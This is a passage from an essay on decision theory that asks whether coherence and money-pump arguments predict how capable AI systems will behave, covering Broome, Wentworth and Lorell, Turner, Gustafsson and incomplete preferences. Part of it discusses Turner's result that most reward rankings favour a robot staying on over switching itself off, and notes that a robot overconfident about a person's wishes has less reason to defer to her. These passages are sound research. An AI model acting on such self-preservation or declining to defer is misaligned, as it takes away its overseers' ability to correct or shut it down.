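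Broome used this problem against a view inspired by David Hume, on which no preference is irrational by itself. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), an essay of his that first appeared in 1993, distinguishes extreme Humeans, who leave it at that, from moderate ones, who add that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational. Most decision theorists hold something like the moderate view. Broome argued that it collapses into the extreme one unless we restrict how people may divide outcomes, and he proposed two ways to do so:

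- *The principle of individuation.* We should treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other, and otherwise as the same outcome.
- *The requirement of indifference.* We may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational agent must be indifferent between any two whose differences couldn't justify a preference.

Under both proposals, Herb's preferences are still cyclical, and therefore irrational, if Renault's presence on the list gives him no good reason to value Fiat shares differently. Maurice avoids the charge of irrationality if staying at home really would be cowardly. But both proposals require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable in themselves, and Humeans deny that such judgements are part of rationality.

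Those judgements can also be difficult. Filipović imagines a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb a real one. To know whether this feeling justifies dividing the outcome, we would already have to know whether Maurice's preference is rational, which is what we were trying to find out by dividing it.

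Dreier's solution was to ask Maurice whether he would still prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he would, his preferences are transitive, and if not, he is irrational. Maurice could never face this choice, because he considers staying at home cowardly whenever he has the option of mountaineering. An observer therefore can't run the test by watching what he does. Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test too, since Herb might honestly say that Fiat considered as an alternative to Renault appeals to him more than Volkswagen does.

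In a different reply, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) argues that decision theory always assumes its description of the options includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice doesn't care about cowardice, there are three outcomes and his preferences are irrational, but if he does care, there are four outcomes and his preferences are rational. In either case, transitivity constrains preferences once the description is fixed, and a separate theory has to choose the description. Filipović answers that this doesn't help with Herb, who clearly cares about the pairings. Filipović suggests instead dividing outcomes less finely and accepting that rationality requires transitivity in some kinds of decision but not in others.

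Mamou also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, since it gives consistent answers however finely we divide a proposition. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 without cowardice and 0 with it, and the two are equally likely. Then staying at home is worth 5, which gives it a single place in Maurice's ranking. But Maurice can reply that his options were always more specific than "staying at home", because he knew each time whether staying would be cowardly.

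These philosophers want to know which preferences are rational, whereas the coherence argument is supposed to predict what machines will do. Broome's restrictions are less useful for prediction, because a machine might care about the pattern of static on a television even if it is irrational to do so. Mamou's approach is more suitable because it starts from what the agent cares about. But then we need to find out what the agent cares about before we can call its behaviour coherent or incoherent.

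### Wentworth and Lorell's theorem

One way to avoid triviality is to decide in advance what the agent's values are about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell assign value only to the state at the final time T. Their agent acts in a deterministic *Markov decision process*, where at each step it observes the whole state and chooses an action, and these together determine the next state. Its policy can depend on the time and the current state.

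The theorem has two parts:

- Some policies can't be optimal unless all final states are equally valuable. In that case the problem is trivial, because every policy is optimal.
- These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices connect all the final states to one another.

For an example, let the states be the three cities, and suppose the traveller can go from any city to any other in one step for free. Consider a policy of always staying put. At the last step:

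- In San Francisco the traveller stays, so San Francisco must be worth at least as much as San Jose and Berkeley.
- In San Jose the traveller stays, so San Jose must be worth at least as much as San Francisco and Berkeley.
- In Berkeley the traveller stays, so Berkeley must be worth at least as much as San Francisco and San Jose.

All three can hold only if the cities are equally valuable. A traveller who even slightly preferred to end up in Berkeley would have gone there.

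When each ride cost $50, staying put was the sensible alternative to going in circles. Here the rides are free, and always staying put is as hard to justify as always moving on to the next city, since both require all three cities to be equally valuable. However, circling until the last step and then always going to Berkeley is an optimal policy for a traveller who wants to end up there, because the circling, though pointless, does no harm.

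To prove the theorem in general, write v(s) for the value of ending in state s. Working backwards from the end, define V(s, t) as the best final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t:

V(s, T) = v(s)

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from each of two states, and at time t it would choose A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that V(A, t + 1) is at least as high as V(B, t + 1), and the second implies the reverse, so the two are equal. Following the policy from A leads to a final state with value V(A, t + 1), and following it from B leads to one with value V(B, t + 1). The two final states are therefore equally valuable.

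Each inconsistency of this kind means that two final states must have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, directly or through others, all of them have the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must have equal value. The agent's remaining choices can't form a cycle between groups, since a cycle would force those groups to be equal too. So we can order the groups and give higher values to those the agent chooses over others. The policy is optimal for these values, which aren't all the same.

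Nobody in this proof trades with the agent or tries to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell use the proof to answer the complaint that every system maximises *something*. They agree that if we could also reward the agent for what it does along the way, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. They ask whether a system maximises utility over some *specific* thing, such as the final state. In their view, coherence is informative about choices far from what the agent cares about, such as choices made today for the sake of something years from now. The theorem can be extended to allow rewards at a few intermediate times, provided there are long stretches without any.

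### Where the theorem stops

The proof depends on the agent facing the same choice after different pasts. Imagine a building with two prize rooms, A and B, and an agent that chooses room A if it came in by the front door and room B if it came in by the side door. If the final state includes only which room the agent is in, these choices are inconsistent unless the agent values the rooms equally. If it also includes which door the agent used, there are four final states, and the agent may like "room A by the front door" and "room B by the side door" best.

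More generally, if only one path leads to each final state, the theorem rules out nothing, because any path the agent takes is the right one for an agent that wants to end up where it leads. The theorem can therefore rule something out only if the state omits some of the past, but the thousand-year book is a goal that requires the state to record the past.

This problem doesn't arise everywhere, because at the level of detail that anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result. It would arise everywhere if the basic laws of physics were reversible and states included the exact position and speed of every particle. The state in 2050 would then determine everything that happened before, and a preference for never using your little finger would be equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. But Wentworth and Lorell's agent has to observe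 the whole state at every step, and no real agent can observe every molecule.

The requirement to observe everything is also the theorem's main limitation. Wentworth and Lorell say it would be easy to let chance affect which state follows another. But if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, the proof fails, because we can no longer work backwards by giving each earlier state a value. The agent might also use the state to store information for later, for example by leaving itself a note. The theorem doesn't include the agent's probabilities, and a fuller one would derive those from its behaviour too, as Savage's does.

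Wentworth and Lorell sketch an extension of the theorem to agents that are only approximately optimal, which they claim is easy. Suppose the traveller who always stays put may fall short of the best final value by up to 1 unit. Then the values of San Francisco and Berkeley, or of any other pair of the cities, could differ by up to 1 unit instead of having to be equal. These allowances add up along a chain. If 99 such links connect 100 final states, the first and last could differ by 99 units. So the extension is most informative when the agent's mistakes are small and the chains are short. It also keeps the other assumptions, so it doesn't provide the general theory of approximately coherent agents that Wentworth thought was missing.

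### Counting utility functions

Shah's construction shows that any behaviour fits *some* utility function over histories. We can also ask how many utility functions fit a given behaviour, or how simple they are. One reader pointed out that no real machine could follow an arbitrary policy over long histories. With 300 yes-or-no observations, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build a table with a separate action for each. Shah agreed with the general idea but noted that a robot that twitches at random is easy to build.

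The AI researcher Alex Turner studied *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same means. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and later choose between outcomes X and Y. There are six ways to rank "off", X and Y without ties. "Off" comes first in two of them, and the robot stays on in the other four. If staying on led to a choice of ten outcomes instead of two, the robot would stay on under ten elevenths of the rankings. Turner proved that in certain kinds of environment, it is optimal to keep options open in this way under most reward functions.

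Turner then connected this result to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, they still do after the labels on the outcomes are swapped. If φ is the swap, the new agent ranks lottery L above lottery M exactly when the old one ranked φ(L) above φ(M), and its utility function gives each outcome o the utility u(φ(o)), where u is the old utility function. So for every relabelled utility function there is a relabelled set of coherent preferences, and the proportion that favours staying on is the same for both. Turner concludes that, in those environments, learning that an agent is coherent gives some evidence that it will prefer to stay on and keep its options open. The strength of this evidence depends on what incoherent agents do. For example, a robot that decides by tossing a coin would stay on half the time, while two thirds of the rankings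 above favour staying on.

The evidence disappears if the outcomes are complete histories of what the agent did and observed. Suppose the robot can give one of two commands at each of ten steps, and its observations depend only on its commands. There are 1,024 possible histories, and 512 of them start with each command. If each history is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, the favourite is equally likely to start with either command. This is true even if one command switches the robot off, as long as the history still includes its later commands, which have no effect. Turner therefore agrees with Shah that we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence over such histories.

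Counting also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose the robot can play one of four tunes as it shuts down, and we count each as a separate outcome. There are then four ways to be off and two to be on, so switching off is best under two thirds of the rankings. To say that most goals favour staying on, we need a reason to think that the tunes don't matter, and that was Broome's problem. We also need a reason to think that an AI system's goals are like a random draw from the possible ones. Turner acknowledges the possible objection that the rewards people give AI systems aren't drawn this way, but he doesn't think it matters much.

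In 2024 Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto proposed to turn this kind of counting into a measurement. So five years after suggesting that formal coherence be abandoned as a way to predict behaviour, Ngo helped to write a new definition of it. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy completely at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. The coherence of a policy is:

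C = (chance of getting it from a random reward function) / (chance of getting it at random)

A score above 1 means that the policy is more typical of reward-seeking than of chance. For a small example, suppose an agent can stay in city A or city B or travel between them, and that it cares about its average reward in the long run. It has four possible policies, so each has a 1/4 chance of being picked at random. Now draw a separate random reward for each of the four moves: staying in A, staying in B, going from A to B and going from B to A. The results are:

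| Policy | Chance from random rewards | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Go to B and stay there | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Keep travelling back and forth | 14/48 | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever city it starts in | 0 | 0 |

Always staying put scores 0 because it is optimal only if both cities offer exactly the same reward, which almost never happens. Travelling back and forth scores above 1 because the agent may enjoy the journeys. If we attach the rewards to the cities instead of the moves, travelling earns the average of the two, which can't beat staying in the better one, so its score falls to 0. The score for going to one city and staying there rises to 2. Even with this measure, whether travelling back and forth is coherent depends on what the agent's rewards are about.

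These chances are hard to calculate directly in larger problems, so Xu, Ngo and Soto trained a classifier to guess whether a policy came from a reward function or was picked at random. If the classifier gives a reward function a probability of 0.9, the coherence is 0.9/0.1 = 9. They also tried a version that favours simple goals by rewarding only some moves.

Xu, Ngo and Soto tested this on about 10,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how many states the policy stayed in, followed by how many options it passed on its way. A small neural network did hardly any better than a standard statistical method, and the classifiers had trouble distinguishing policies based on a few rewards from policies based on many. They described the model as "somewhat hacky and inelegant". It isn't practical for real AI systems yet, because it requires finding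 optimal policies, which is rarely possible outside small problems.

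## Choices made in sequence: foresight, planning and preferences that change

An agent's preferences over outcomes don't determine how it will act over a series of choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe how an agent ranks lotteries at one moment. To get from that ranking to a series of choices, we also need a choice rule, and with a bad one, even an agent that satisfies every axiom can follow a dominated strategy. Suppose a dealer offers someone $10 today, and will offer them $100 tomorrow if they refuse. Someone who wants as much money as possible but treats each choice as their last will take the $10. Their preferences are fine, but their choice rule leaves them with $90 less than they could have had.

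### Three rules for a decision tree

A *decision tree* is a diagram of a series of choices. It has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where luck picks one, and every path ends in an outcome. A *plan* specifies what the agent will do at each choice node it might reach. There are three standard rules for getting through a tree:

- A *myopic* agent chooses at each node as if it would never choose again.
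- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and picks the option that leads to the best result, given those predictions.
- A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at nodes where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

Sophisticated agents use *backward induction*. They start with the last choices in the tree, work out what they would do there, and replace each choice with its result. They repeat this for the choices before those, until they reach the first. An agent that would take the $100 tomorrow sees that today's choice is really between $10 and $100.

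The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rules with Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens. He would most like to hear them sing and then go home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay for ever. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. A naive Ulysses sets off on the plan he likes best without asking whether he will keep to it, and ends up on the island. The encyclopedia treats naive and myopic choice as the same, but Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* separates them because a naive agent looks at the whole decision tree.

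### Three cents for a cup of coffee

Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she likes three better. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose she would pay a few cents to satisfy each preference.

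She has a cup with one lump. A waiter offers her three lumps instead, then two, then one, charging a cent for each change. If she is myopic, she accepts every offer and ends up with one lump again, three cents poorer.

The person who started the LessWrong discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* was right that an agent could see this scheme coming, and Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats it. Suppose the drinker knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the waiter will leave as soon as she refuses one. By backward induction:

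1. At the third offer she would have two lumps, and she would pay a cent to get one.
2. So accepting the second offer would lead to one lump and a total cost of three cents. Refusing it would leave her with three lumps and a cost of one cent, which she prefers, so she would refuse.
3. So accepting the first offer leads to three lumps for a cent. She prefers that to the cup she has, and accepts.

She makes one trade and gets a cup she prefers to her original. Her preferences still form a cycle, but they haven't made her lose anything she could have kept.

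### A pump for agents with foresight

Wlodek Rabinowicz had already found a way to exploit such an agent in *Money Pump with Foresight*, where the exploiter persists after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, replaced it with a shorter scheme. The drinker again has one lump and again knows what is coming. The waiter makes up to three offers, and leaves once she accepts one:

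1. She can pay a cent and keep her cup with one lump.
2. She can swap it for a cup with two lumps, for free.
3. She can swap it for a cup with three lumps, for free.

At the third offer, she would take three lumps. So at the second, she would be choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. That means at the first, she is choosing between one lump for a cent and two lumps for nothing. She prefers one lump for a cent, so she pays. But if she had refused all three offers, she would have had the same cup and kept the cent.

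The sophisticated drinker pays a cent for the cup she already had because this makes the waiter go away, which protects her from her own later choices. A myopic drinker does better. She sees no reason to pay for her own cup, refuses the two lumps, and then takes the three lumps for free, which she prefers to her original cup. So the old scheme exploits myopic agents but not sophisticated ones, and the new scheme does the opposite. We can't say that a particular series of offers exploits cyclic preferences without knowing the agent's choice rule.

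The loss can also be much larger than a cent. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of offers, a sophisticated agent would pay over $1,000,000 to keep what it already had, if adding the same small sum to every option never changes its preferences.

The new scheme also needs a weaker assumption about foresight. In the older one, the agent has to predict what it would do at nodes it could reach only by making a mistake, and it isn't obvious that it should trust itself to choose well there. If it expects to make further mistakes at those nodes, it may be right to refuse the first trade, and then it never reaches them. In the new scheme, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a problem *BI-terminating*. For these problems, the agent only needs to stay rational, and trust itself to stay rational, at nodes it can reach without a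 mistake. The drinker can't reach the third offer without a mistake, because she would have to turn down two lumps knowing that she would end up with three. So if she reaches the second offer without a mistake, she accepts it, and this makes it a mistake to refuse the first.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed another way out, *self-regulation*. The agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. The drinker's preferences are cyclic, so for each cup there is another she likes better, and it is hard to say which she would pick. But she has a reason not to pick one lump for a cent, because she prefers one lump for free both to that and to everything she likes less than that. A self-regulating drinker therefore refuses to pay.

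Gustafsson thinks the backward-induction argument still shows that this refusal is irrational. He also has a money pump for self-regulating agents. The drinker starts with equal chances of one, two or three lumps, and the waiter offers to leave her alone for a cent. If she refuses, he waits until she has her cup and then offers to swap it for the one she prefers to it, for two cents. She knows she will accept the trade whichever cup she gets. So she is choosing between equal chances of the three cups at a cost of one cent and the same chances at a cost of two. She wouldn't have picked either at the start, so self-regulation doesn't forbid either, and she pays the cent.

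### From cycles to transitivity

Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. A second drinker, who cares only about taste, prefers one lump to three but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. His strict preferences form no cycle, but his preferences aren't transitive, because he finds three lumps at least as good as two and two at least as good as one, but three worse than one.

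Gustafsson turns preferences like these into a strict cycle by using lotteries. Suppose someone draws a ball that may be red, green or blue, and the drinker can choose between these lotteries:

| Lottery | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one lump | three lumps | two lumps |
| Second | three lumps | two lumps | one lump |
| Third | two lumps | one lump | three lumps |

The first lottery is better than the second if the ball is red, the second is better than the third if it is blue, and the third is better than the first if it is green. The two lotteries in each pair are equally good on the other two colours. If the drinker always prefers a lottery that is better on one colour and at least as good on the others, he strictly prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The waiter can then use the same scheme as before, with lotteries instead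 of cups.

This argument covers all violations of transitivity only if the agent has no preferential gaps, so it assumes completeness. It also assumes a dominance condition like the one Baccelli and Hartmann found in Savage's postulates.

### Before and after the draw

The money pump against violations of independence has the same structure as Yudkowsky's example with the switch and the coin toss. Suppose an agent prefers $24,000 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $27,000. But when it has only a 34% chance of getting to play, it prefers the gamble, which means it prefers a 33% overall chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. No utility function fits both preferences.

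The agent that scores a gamble by averaging its expected payoff and its worst payoff has these preferences:

- $24,000 for sure: (24,000 + 0 × 0 + 24,000) / 2 = 24,000
- 33/34 chance of $27,000: (26,206 + 0) / 2 = 13,103
- 34% chance of $24,000: (8,160 + 0) / 2 = 4,080
- 33% chance of $27,000: (8,910 + 0) / 2 = 4,455

In the first version of the pump, the prize starts as $24,000. Before the draw, the agent can pay a cent to replace the prize with the gamble. If it gets to play, it can pay another cent to switch back. A myopic agent pays at each opportunity, so it ends up with $24,000 less two cents if it gets to play and loses one cent if it doesn't. Either way, it would have done better by leaving the prize alone.

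A sophisticated agent knows that it would switch back after the draw, so it declines to pay for the first switch. It gets a 34% chance of $24,000, although it would have preferred a 33% chance of $27,000. This outcome is disappointing for the agent, but its strategy is not dominated. A resolute agent pays one cent to switch, keeps the gamble after the draw, and gets the lottery it wanted.

To exploit the sophisticated agent, Gustafsson starts with the lottery it prefers, where the prize is now the gamble. Before the draw, the agent can pay a cent to rule out a later swap. If it doesn't pay and gets to play, it can swap the gamble for $24,000 for free. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing the 34% chance of $24,000. It prefers the 33% chance of $27,000, even after paying a cent, so it pays. The agent that averages expected and worst payoffs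 would pay up to $375. But the agent could have had the same gamble for nothing by refusing both offers, so paying leaves it worse off whether or not it gets to play.

| Choice rule | Prize starts as $24,000 | Prize starts as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Switches and switches back, and loses one or two cents for nothing | Pays nothing and takes the $24,000 if it gets to play |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing and keeps the $24,000 as the prize | Pays a cent for what it could have kept for free |
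| Resolute | Pays a cent for the gamble and keeps it | Refuses both offers and keeps the gamble |

An agent can have complete and transitive preferences and never pick a dominated gamble in a single choice, yet still follow a dominated strategy over a series of choices. Whether it does depends on its choice rule.

Independence also rules out agents that prefer the $24,000 when it is certain but, before the draw, are indifferent between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. For this case, Gustafsson reduces the $24,000 prize slightly. If the agent still prefers a sure $23,999 to the gamble, its preferences reverse as before, because before the draw it considers a 34% chance of $23,999 worse than a 34% chance of $24,000, and therefore worse than a 33% chance of $27,000. This step requires transitivity and a dominance condition, and Gustafsson relies on completeness to exclude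 agents with a preferential gap between the two original lotteries.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity assumes all three of the other axioms, and even so he calls it only almost a money-pump argument. An agent that violates continuity might pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of disaster, however tiny. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return. Gustafsson notes that an agent can satisfy the other three axioms, violate continuity, and still be immune to any pump that guarantees a loss. One such agent cares first about lowering the chance of the worst outcome, then about the chance of the next worst, and so on. So even if every money-pump argument succeeds, an agent could avoid guaranteed losses without maximising expected utility.

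### What the pumps assume

After the draw, the sophisticated agent compares $24,000 with the gamble and ignores how it got there. Under the premise Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, whether it is rational to choose an option at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. In this sense, these agents are memoryless even when they have perfect foresight.

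The economist Peter Hammond made a stronger assumption, often called *consequentialism*. In Gustafsson's statement of it, an agent follows a plan exactly when it would pick that plan's lottery in a single choice between all the available plans. Hammond argued that only preferences with the structure of expected utility always allow an agent to carry out the plan it initially considers best. The agent in the draw doesn't carry out its plan, because it wants to keep the gamble at first but later gives it up.

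The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to combining this assumption with backward induction. Backward induction makes sense if your aim at each moment is to get the best of what is still available, whereas Hammond's assumption makes sense if your aim is to get the best of what was available at the start. After the draw, an agent with the first aim would choose the $24,000, and an agent with the second would choose the gamble. Gustafsson answers that the two aims never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, and that an agent that can't satisfy both is irrational. But this answer works only if a rational agent has to have both aims.

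The money pumps also assume that the agent knows the decision tree. Gustafsson includes this assumption because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. Knowing the tree can even cause the loss. If the coffee drinker hadn't known about the second and third offers, she would not have paid to keep her own cup.

The last major premise is that preferences stay fixed. Ulysses also gives something up to restrict his later choices, but his preferences needn't be inconsistent at any one time. He wants to go home, and later he will want to stay. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent at different times to different people in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither person is irrational, so perhaps an agent that loses money over time isn't irrational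 either. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the two people want different things, whereas the coffee drinker wants the same things throughout. This reply assumes that preferences stay fixed. If an agent's preferences change, its earlier and later selves are in conflict, and a loss no longer shows that its preferences at any one time are inconsistent.

### McClennen, Machina and the case for keeping to a plan

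The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both defended preferences that violate independence and rejected the assumption that agents should use sophisticated choice. McClennen held that an agent can decide at the start to keep the gamble and then keep it.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. If the past didn't matter, the mother would now be back where she started and would want to toss the coin again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems rational. Gustafsson's explanation is that she cares about fairness. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, so the mother can ignore the past once we describe the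 outcomes properly.

Gustafsson objects to resolute choice by asking how a plan is supposed to control what the agent does later. One possibility is that the agent acts against its preferences, keeping the gamble although it would now prefer the $24,000. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already take into account everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended such behaviour on the grounds that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that, after the draw, the alternative to following the plan is taking the $24,000, which the agent prefers.

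McClennen also suggested that adopting a plan can change the agent's preferences, so that after the draw it wants the gamble. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for money-pump arguments, because the agent avoids the loss by giving up the preferences that would have caused it. He adds that if an agent can change its preferences at will, doing so is another option and belongs in the decision tree. We can then attach a high enough price to that option that the agent won't take it, and the pump works again. He makes the same reply to the idea that a plan leaves the agent unable to deviate, since adopting such a plan would be like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast.

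A third possibility is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans, so it ranks keeping the gamble as planned and taking the $24,000 in breach of the plan as outcomes in their own right. This raises Broome's problem of how finely to divide outcomes. Gustafsson's answer, which resembles Broome's, is that we should treat two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational agent has to be indifferent between them. He then argues that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons for it are gone, and that regretting a missed chance to keep something for free is caring about sunk costs. Like Broome's restrictions, these judgements don't follow from the axioms.

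### Rational agents and capable agents

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires preferences to satisfy the axioms. He assumes that preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter to him how often anyone meets such a waiter, and he says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But to predict what capable machines will be like, we need to know how often they will face these situations and how much they will lose, because a weakness that rarely causes a loss, and then only a tiny one, may not be worth repairing.

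The same difference matters when judging the ways out. Ahmed pointed out that a self-regulating agent keeps its money by refusing the waiter's first offer, even if refusing is irrational. Gustafsson reasonably calls this irrelevant to his question, but it matters a lot to someone asking whether competition or training would eliminate such an agent.

Resolute choice is a more serious problem for the prediction. A program could list every plan in a tree, score each by the average of its expected and worst payoffs, and carry out the best one without reconsidering. It would never follow a dominated plan, because a plan that is at least as good as another however the chances turn out, and better in some case with positive probability, gets a higher score. But it would violate independence, so it wouldn't be an expected-utility maximiser. Gustafsson could still call it irrational for refusing the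 $24,000 after the draw, but his argument depends on treating preferences as a real mental ranking that the program acts against. If its preferences are only its dispositions to choose, then it prefers the gamble at that point, and an observer has to know its history to predict that choice.

The program needs the whole decision tree in advance, which is rarely possible outside a simple game. When it gets an offer that isn't in the tree, it has to make a new plan. If it ignores what happened before, it may undo an earlier choice that it paid for.

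People seem to escape simple money pumps too. Gustafsson cites research by Hal Arkes and colleagues which found that people don't let anyone pump money out of them indefinitely. He suggests that those who change their preferences have learned the lesson of the money-pump arguments. But someone might instead keep the same preferences and just stop trading. Omohundro's self-improving machine would have a similar choice when it found that it could be pumped. It could change its preferences to fit the axioms, or keep them and change its choice rule.

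## Whether an agent must rank every pair of options

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent already ranks every pair of options, so anyone who relies on them needs a separate argument for completeness. The simplest argument is that an agent has to choose something. Suppose someone repeatedly offers it X or Y. On this view, if it always takes X, it prefers X, and if it sometimes takes X and sometimes Y, it is indifferent. Its preferences must then be complete, because any pattern of choices shows either a preference or indifference.

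Economists who study revealed preference often infer what consumers prefer from what they buy. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when they could also have afforded 5 apples and 2 oranges. The economist records a preference for the bundle they bought. This method assumes that the consumer ranks all the bundles, so economists can't use it to find out whether they do. People toss a coin when they find two options equally good, but also when they have no idea how the options compare.

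### Adding a dollar

We can tell these cases apart by making one option slightly better. In Thornley's example, an agent chooses between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, and doesn't mind which it gets. If we add a dollar to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot. If the agent instead chooses between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, it may again not strictly prefer either. But in this case, the agent may well still have no strict preference after we add a dollar to the egg.

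If the agent were indifferent between the egg (A) and the album (B), then its preference for the egg with a dollar (A+) over the egg alone would imply that it also prefers A+ to B, just as it does with the pots. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

This inference needs indifference to be transitive, which it isn't for Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who cares only about taste. He prefers one lump of sugar to three but is indifferent between two lumps and either of those. In this test, his preferences look like they have a gap, although he ranks every pair of cups. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which conditions such tests need to reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests needn't reveal any obstacle to rational choice. Someone with a gap between the egg and the album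 can still choose sensibly from A, A+ and B by taking either A+ or B.

### More than one utility function

Robert Aumann, the economist who first worked out expected utility without completeness, called that axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of them all, in a remark that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes. Without completeness, a single utility function can no longer represent the agent's preferences, but a set of them can. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the standard version of this result. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, and every lottery is at least as good as itself, then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries L and M:

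L ≽ M if and only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's according to every u in U

The agent has a gap wherever the functions disagree. Suppose there are two of them, and each dollar adds 0.1 to both:

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 8 |
| Egg and $1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Egg and $20 | 12 | 10 |
| Album | 8 | 10 |

With $1 added, the egg still scores higher on u₁ and lower on u₂. With $20 added, it scores higher on u₁ and the same on u₂, so the agent now strictly prefers it. Completeness is the special case in which one function is enough to represent the agent's preferences.

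Aumann's own theorem, from 1962, gives a single function that respects all the agent's strict preferences and indifferences but doesn't show which pairs the agent leaves unranked. The average of u₁ and u₂ is one such function. It assigns 9 to both the egg and the album, and 9.1 to the egg with a dollar. An agent that maximised this average would never act against the original agent's preferences. However, it would always take the egg with a dollar over the album, while the original agent might take either.

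In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) represent a person's preferences with a set of utility functions. In their model, a robot learns what a person wants by observing her choices, then decides whether to act on its own or let her decide. Developers commonly train language models on choices in which a person must pick the better of two answers. If she can't compare the answers, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the inconsistency as error. If the robot is also too sure of its own estimate of her wishes, it has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her select several options at once and have the robot learn several utility functions.

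They consider two rules for which options she might select. Suppose three options are worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) on her two utilities. If she keeps every option that no other option dominates, she keeps all three. If she keeps only options that are best on at least one utility, she drops (1, 1). So even when we know all her utilities, we need a choice rule to predict what she will select.

### A pump that permits a loss

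The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against preferential gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. For instance, A− could be the egg with a small scratch. The agent starts with A and knows that it will get up to two offers:

1. It can swap A for B.
2. If it accepts, it can then swap B for A−.

There are three ways this can go:

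- The agent refuses the first offer and keeps A. Nothing in the tree is better by its own preferences.
- It accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.
- It accepts both offers and ends up with A−. This is a dominated strategy, because it could have kept A.

The agent's preferences permit each swap, since it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−, but they don't require either. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with the scratched egg a quarter of the time. By contrast, the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences strictly prefers the option that costs her a cent, given what she knows she would do later. Decision theorists call her pump *forcing* and Chang's *non-forcing*.

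Someone who accepts Gustafsson's premise of decision-tree separability can still object, because the premise makes the past irrelevant at the second offer. If an agent that had never owned the egg could permissibly choose A−, so can this agent. Rationality then allows a sure loss, which one might blame on the gap.

### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley rejects that premise. He proposes that the agent never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, such an agent can't choose A− after giving up A, so it keeps B.

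We also need to check that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It moves on, and the policy then forces it to take Z although it prefers Y. In that case:

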